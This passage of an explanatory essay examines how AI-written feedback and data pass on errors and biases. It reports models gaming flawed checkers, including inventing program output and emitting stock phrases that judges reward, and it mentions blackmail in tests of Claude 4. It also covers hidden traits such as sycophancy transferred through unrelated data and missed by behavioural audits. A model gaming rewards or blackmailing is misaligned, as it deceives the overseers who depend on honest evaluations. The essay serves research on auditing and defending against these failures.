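The written standard can therefore replace a proof checker only in part, and audits are needed for the rest. An audit can reveal cases the standard failed to cover, as the blackmail tests did for Claude 4, and people can then decide what the model should have done. But it covers only the situations someone thought to test or an automated auditor happened to find. If 300 test conversations show no failures, the failure rate in that kind of conversation could still be about 1%, and the rate elsewhere could be higher. Kutasov and colleagues report a 0% rate for Claude Opus 4.5 on tests of blackmail and similar behavior, but say their audits cannot rule out catastrophic actions in other situations.

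Automated audits are cheaper, but they may share the weaknesses of the training they are supposed to check. *AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective* (Dung and Mai, 2025) gives the example of ten safeguards that each fail 10% of the time. If their failures are independent, all ten fail together once in 10 billion cases, but if they always fail in the same cases, all ten fail together 10% of the time, as often as a single safeguard would. When related models write the demonstrations, grade the responses and run the audits, their failures are unlikely to be independent. Human auditors also make mistakes, but their mistakes are more likely to differ from the models' mistakes.

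## Errors, biases and hidden traits that AI-written data passes on

Suppose an AI judge picks the worse of two responses 10% of the time. If its mistakes are random, they largely cancel out over many comparisons, and a model trained on them still learns to write better responses. If the mistakes always favor the longer response, the model also learns to write longer ones.

### Random errors and consistent ones

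A common description of AI feedback is that it is low-noise and high-bias. *Accelerating Unbiased LLM Evaluation via Synthetic Feedback* (2025) explains the contrast with human feedback. Human judgements are expensive, so developers collect few of them and random variation makes their average unreliable. AI judgements are cheap enough to collect in bulk, which removes most of the random variation but leaves any consistent bias. With n independent judgements, the expected squared error of their average is

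bias² + variance/n.

Suppose two models are equally good. With 100 human comparisons, one model's estimated win rate has a standard error of 5 percentage points. An AI judge that slightly favors that model's style might pick it 55% of the time. With 100,000 AI comparisons, the standard error is only 0.16 points, but the estimate is still 5 points too high. This calculation treats human judgement as unbiased because it is the standard of comparison, though people can also share a preference for long or flattering answers.

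A single verdict from an AI judge can still be noisy. Li and colleagues had a judge check 1,000 responses 16 times each against lists of requirements, such as a word limit. The judge gave the same verdict on every requirement all 16 times for only 24% of the responses. But reinforcement learning with this judge worked well, including on kinds of tasks that were not in the training data.

The 24% figure sounds worse than it is. If each response had five requirements and each verdict had a 1.8% chance of being wrong, all 80 verdicts would be right about 23% of the time. But a response earned a reward only if the judge considered every requirement met. At this hypothetical error rate, a response that met all five would earn the reward 91% of the time, and one that failed a single requirement would earn it 2% of the time.

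Li and colleagues argue that the noise canceled out because it affected individual requirements and not the overall verdict. That can't be the whole explanation, since one wrong verdict is enough to cost a good response its reward. A formula in a survey of 58 studies by Gupta and Joshi (2026), *Checking the Checkers*, explains the result better. If a judge accepts a share t of good responses and a share f of bad ones, and its errors are otherwise random, the average reward is

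f + (t − f)·r*,

where r* is 1 for a good response and 0 for a bad one. RLVR subtracts each group's average reward, which removes the first f. The remaining signal is t − f times its full strength, or about 90% in the example.

Training can tolerate much more noise than this. In one study that Gupta and Joshi cite, researchers reversed the rewards on 40% of the questions, which reduces t − f to 0.2. Qwen2.5-7B still reached 72.0% on a set of competition math problems, compared with 75.9% without the reversals. But Llama-3.1-8B collapsed when only 30% were reversed, although the formula predicts only slower learning.

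### Errors that a model can learn to trigger

In *Delay, Plateau, or Collapse*, Egashira, Vero and colleagues (2026) compared random and consistent errors. They trained models with 1.7 and 7 billion parameters to add and subtract decimal numbers, using an accurate checker to which they deliberately added errors.

Random errors by the checker slowed learning but had little effect on final accuracy. A rule that rejected correct answers in a particular format had the same result, because the models learned to avoid that format. Rules that accepted wrong answers did more damage. Accuracy leveled off at 64.3% when the checker accepted any answer containing the word "Certainly", compared with 85.6% with an accurate checker. It fell to 0.6% when the word was "python".

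A model can start with "Certainly" and still do the arithmetic properly. It stops improving once nearly every answer earns the reward, because the reward no longer distinguishes right answers from wrong ones. With "python", the model learned to write something that looked like a program and make up its output instead of doing the arithmetic.

The checker's initial error rate would not have predicted this collapse. If few of the model's first answers contain the trigger word, the checker will seem very accurate when tested on them. Egashira and colleagues also found a case in which accepting more wrong answers did less harm. Training leveled off when the checker accepted wrong answers on both sides of the true value, but collapsed when it accepted them asymmetrically.

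AI judges have similar weaknesses without anyone adding them. Gupta and Joshi report that Llama-3-70B accepted on average 80.6% of responses that consisted only of a symbol or a stock opening phrase, and GPT-4o accepted 14.6%. In a training run that used a judge with this weakness, 94% of the trained model's outputs became "Thought Process:". Those judges date from 2024, but the problem could recur with any judge that has a weakness training can exploit.

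### Judges that drift or learn a shortcut

Training a model on its own verdicts can also make it a worse judge. Li and colleagues asked a model to infer from a conversation what the user wanted and then decide whether a response provided it. Each time they retrained the model on its own verdicts, it accepted fewer of the same responses. Eventually it rejected nearly all of them, though its individual criticisms still sounded reasonable.

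Li and colleagues present this as a consequence of the data processing inequality, but the inequality doesn't imply that the judge will become stricter. The always-yes collapse described earlier drifts in the opposite direction. In both cases, nothing outside the loop keeps the standard constant.

The judge described earlier, which learned to recognize length and style, had the opposite problem. Its labels came from outside and were correct, but Google's Gemini models had written all the right solutions and Xiaomi's MiMo models all the wrong ones. The judge probably learned style first because length takes much less computation to recognize than a mathematical error. Li and colleagues say it did so because style was the more information-efficient signal, but style and correctness divided the examples in this dataset identically, so they carried the same information about the labels.

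### Small preferences that accumulate

An AI judge may prefer responses that resemble its own. Suppose it picks its own style over another 55% of the time. Under the standard preference formula, this corresponds to a score difference of ln(0.55/0.45), or about 0.2. If the penalty for moving away from the original model has strength 0.2, one round of training, carried to its optimum, would multiply the odds of the judge's style by e, or about 2.7. A model that used each style half the time would then use the judge's style 73% of the time.

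If the next round starts from this model and applies the same preference, the odds are multiplied again. After five rounds, the model uses the judge's style 99.3% of the time. If every round starts from the original model instead, the share stays at 73%.

Roe, Sanderson and colleagues (2026) found a similar difference in *Iterative Finetuning is Mostly Idempotent*. They gave models traits such as superstitious optimism, then trained them for several rounds with direct preference optimization, which adjusts a model directly from pairs of preferred and rejected responses. The preferred response came from the latest model and the rejected one from the original. The traits reliably grew stronger, in some runs to an extreme, when each round continued from the previous model, but mostly held steady or faded when each round restarted from the original.

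The latest model's response always won in these experiments, which is a much stronger preference than a real judge is likely to have for its own writing. The experiments show what self-preference can do over repeated training, but not how strong it is in current judges.

The traits rarely grew without preference training. Roe and colleagues also fine-tuned models on documents written by their predecessors, and a trait became clearly stronger in only 12 of 270 trials. This fits the earlier result that training on unselected samples produces no change on average.

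Measures of variety can miss this kind of narrowing. In the preference experiments, the models' word choices at first became less predictable as the trait grew, so a measure based on word choice would have shown more variety even as more of the responses expressed the same attitude. In an extreme case, the sentences also became very short and repetitive.

Repeated selection can remove minority views in the same way, even if the judge's scores accurately reflect public opinion, because the model is trained to maximize a popularity score. Liu and colleagues warn that combining everyone's preferences into one score can systematically favor majority groups. Suppose 70% of people prefer one way of answering a question and 30% prefer another. With the same penalty as before, a model that started with an even split would give the majority's answer 98.6% of the time after one round. After a second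 round, it would give the minority's answer about once in 4,800 responses.

### Traits hidden in unrelated data

In 2025 Cloud and colleagues discovered that a model can pass on a trait through data that seem to have nothing to do with it. They called this subliminal learning. Nief, Fu and colleagues (2026), in *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact*, describe the usual experiment:

1. Researchers instruct a model to love a certain animal, then ask it to continue sequences of random numbers.
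2. A filter removes every answer that contains anything except numbers and separators.
3. A fresh copy of the same model, without the instruction, trains on about 10,000 of the remaining answers.
4. The researchers ask this student about its favorite animal.

In one of Nief and colleagues' versions, the share of a Qwen model's answers that mentioned wolves rose from 8.9% to 50.4%. Cloud and colleagues also observed the effect with program code and written reasoning. *Defence against the dark arts of distillation* (2026) adds eight new tasks. *Subliminal Learning Crosses Modalities* (2026) studies transfer between modalities (kinds of data, such as text and images), which earlier work had not examined. *Cross-Trait Transfer in Subliminal Learning* (2026) finds that the student may pick up a related trait rather than the same one, such as a preference for a similar color.

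Cloud and colleagues proved a theorem that explains why a shared starting point helps. Suppose training moves the teacher's weights by a small amount Δ_T. On an input x, this changes the teacher's outputs by about G_xΔ_T, where the matrix G_x describes how each output depends on each weight. A student with the same initial weights takes one small step of size η toward the teacher's outputs. For a squared-error loss, its weights change by

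Δ_S = η Σ_x G_xᵀG_xΔ_T.

The overlap between the two changes is then

Δ_T · Δ_S = η Σ_x ‖G_xΔ_T‖² ≥ 0.

The overlap can't be negative, whatever the inputs are about. If the teacher's change was a step that reduced its loss on some task, the student's step can't increase that loss, as long as both steps are small enough.

For example, a model might have two weights. It outputs the number w₁ + 0.1w₂, and its preference for owls depends only on w₂. If the teacher's w₂ rises by 1, its output rises by 0.1. A student trained to match that output raises w₁ by about 0.099 and w₂ by about 0.01, so its preference for owls rises slightly. If the student's output were w₁ − 0.1w₂ instead, the same training would lower w₂. A student that shares the teacher's structure can recover much more of the change when it trains on many outputs that depend on the weights in different ways.

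The theorem covers only one small training step. *Quantum Subliminal Learning* (2026) points out that later steps aren't guaranteed to keep moving the student toward the teacher. Kitkana and Arora (2026), in *Sustained Gradient Alignment Mediates Subliminal Learning in a Multi-Step Setting*, tested this with small networks that read handwritten digits. The teacher had ten outputs for the digits and three that had no meaning. The student started from the same initial weights as the teacher and trained only to match the three meaningless outputs on images of random noise. It then recognized 55% of real digits, compared with 10% by chance, without having trained on any. Its training steps overlapped very slightly with the direction that improves digit recognition, and removing this overlap reduced its accuracy to 10%.

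The trait seems to correspond largely to one direction in a language model's internal activity. *Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation* (Blank, Bhatia and colleagues, 2026) found that an instruction such as "You love cats" shifts this activity in a fairly constant way, and that the student learns a similar shift. When the researchers removed the shift from the teacher while it wrote its numbers, the student acquired almost none of the trait.

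Subliminal learning is consistent with the data processing inequality. The numbers the teacher generates contain information about it, and the weights the student shares with the teacher help the student use that information. Averaging usually makes generated data more useful, but it also makes the hidden trait clearer. According to *Why Subliminal Learning Needs So Much Data* (2026), demonstrations of subliminal learning typically need tens of thousands of examples, mainly to average out the randomness in the teacher's sampling. New answers to old prompts worked as well as answers to new prompts.

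### How far hidden traits spread

Early experiments found little or no transfer of traits through numbers between different models. Tang, Anand and Paulo (2026) ran many more combinations and found some transfer, reported in *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining*. They counted how often a student became more likely than every control student to name the target animal. The control students had each trained on numbers from an unaltered model. The first three rows of the table are for Pythia models of the same size.

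| Teacher and student | Runs above every control | Median increase in those runs |
|---|---|---|
| Same model | 97% | 35.3 points |
| Same initial weights, training data in a different order | 47% | 6.0 points |
| Different initial weights and data order | 19% | 0.8 points |
| Different sizes | 18% | 1.9 points |
| Different architectures | 14% | 2.5 points |

Transfer does not require a shared starting point, but it is much weaker and less reliable without one. The strongest transfer between different Pythia models often came after long training that also damaged the student's general language ability.

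The fine-tuning method may also matter, but the evidence conflicts. Most of these experiments use low-rank adaptation (LoRA), which trains a small set of added weights and leaves the original ones unchanged. Nief and colleagues found that the effect disappeared when they trained all the weights, but Tang and colleagues still observed it in a 160-million-parameter model.

Vo, Nguyen and colleagues (2026), in *Slow Decay and Silenced Expression*, tested how long a trait lasts when it passes from model to model. They trained a Qwen model to favor owls, trained a fresh copy of the original model on numbers it wrote, and then trained each new copy on numbers from the one before. The first student mentioned owls in 55.6% of its answers and the tenth in 21.1%, while the original model never did in 300 answers. These figures come from three chains, two of which the researchers chose because many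 of the teacher's answers passed the filter, so the trait might appear less often in a typical chain.

Natural language may carry traits between models more easily than numbers do. In *Verbalizing Subliminal Learning Effects Using Text Optimization*, Hu, Koyejo and Potts (2026) used a model to select the comparisons in an existing preference dataset that best agreed with an instruction, such as one to be sycophantic. Training on these comparisons made models more sycophantic, including models other than the one used for selection. A biased model can therefore pass on a trait by choosing data, without writing any of it. For alignment training, this is probably a more realistic concern than traits passed on through random numbers, since AI judges routinely select and label responses.

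### Precautions and how well they have worked

Keeping the evaluator fixed prevents it from drifting with the model it trains. Li and colleagues cite an Anthropic system for long tasks, in which using a separate, fixed evaluator gave large gains over having a single agent produce and judge the work. Because the evaluator was also separate, the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of keeping it fixed. A fixed evaluator also keeps its own biases, and repeated training pulls the model toward them. It can also become less useful as the model improves. In one study in Gupta and Joshi's survey, the share of wrong answers that a verifier rejected fell from 68% to 17% as the models writing the answers became stronger.

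Using judges from several model families helps less than it would if the judges were independent. Gupta and Joshi cite a finding that nine leading judges provide only about as much independent information as two, which corresponds to a correlation of about 0.44 if all pairs of judges are equally correlated. Tang and colleagues' results imply that changing the generator's family should protect better against traits hidden in numbers, but Hu and colleagues' results show that it may not protect against biased preference data.

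Researchers can use a sample of human judgements to measure an AI judge's bias and correct for it. Suppose an AI judge prefers model A in 60% of 100,000 comparisons. People then judge 400 of the same pairs and prefer A in 52% of them, compared with 59% for the AI judge. Subtracting the 7-point difference from 60% gives a corrected estimate of 53%. If the people and the AI disagree on 20% of the pairs, the standard error is about 2.2 points, compared with 2.5 for the human judgements alone. The correction removes the bias, but the AI judgements add much precision only if they usually agree with the human ones.

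*A Statistical Framework for Alignment with Biased AI Feedback* (2026) applies a correction during training and reports better results than mixing human labels with a larger number of biased AI labels. The human sample needs to be recent and to include the groups whose views matter. Liu and colleagues describe PRISM, a dataset that records the backgrounds of 1,500 participants from 75 countries and can be used to check how well a judge predicts each group's preferences.

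In a direct test, balancing the sources of data corrected the judge that had learned to rely on length and style. This works only for shortcuts that someone has noticed. A simple check is to try predicting the labels from length or source alone. If either predicts them well, a judge could learn to use it as a shortcut.

Hidden traits still pass on when the text is filtered, since the experiments already remove every visible reference to them. Changing the text more thoroughly can help. *Subliminal Learning is Non-Semantic Distillation* (2026) notes that shuffling the numbers or paraphrasing responses destroyed the signal in earlier studies. But when Tang and colleagues preserved only how often each number appeared, 40% to 92% of the effect remained in Pythia models.

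Hu and colleagues tested SALVE, a method for auditing the data before training. It searches for the instruction that would make a model most likely to produce the dataset. SALVE first optimizes a string of numerical values that takes the place of an instruction, then asks the model to put these values into words and keeps the sentences that best predict the data. In 18 of 20 attempts on number sequences, the instruction it found named the right animal. A closely related method succeeded 17 times, and seven methods in wider use never did. SALVE also recovered traits from datasets that had not changed the student's behavior. Some of these datasets did change that behavior when the researchers altered the training method, so finding a trait in such a dataset isn't necessarily a false alarm.

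The results of behavioral audits depend on the test conditions. Vo and colleagues trained every model in their chains with Qwen's standard background instructions. When they removed these instructions, the tenth-generation students never mentioned owls in 180 answers, although their internal activity still showed the shift associated with the trait. They then added a student's internal shift to the original model, again without the instructions, and that model mentioned owls. A developer who tested the students only without the instructions would have concluded that the trait was gone.
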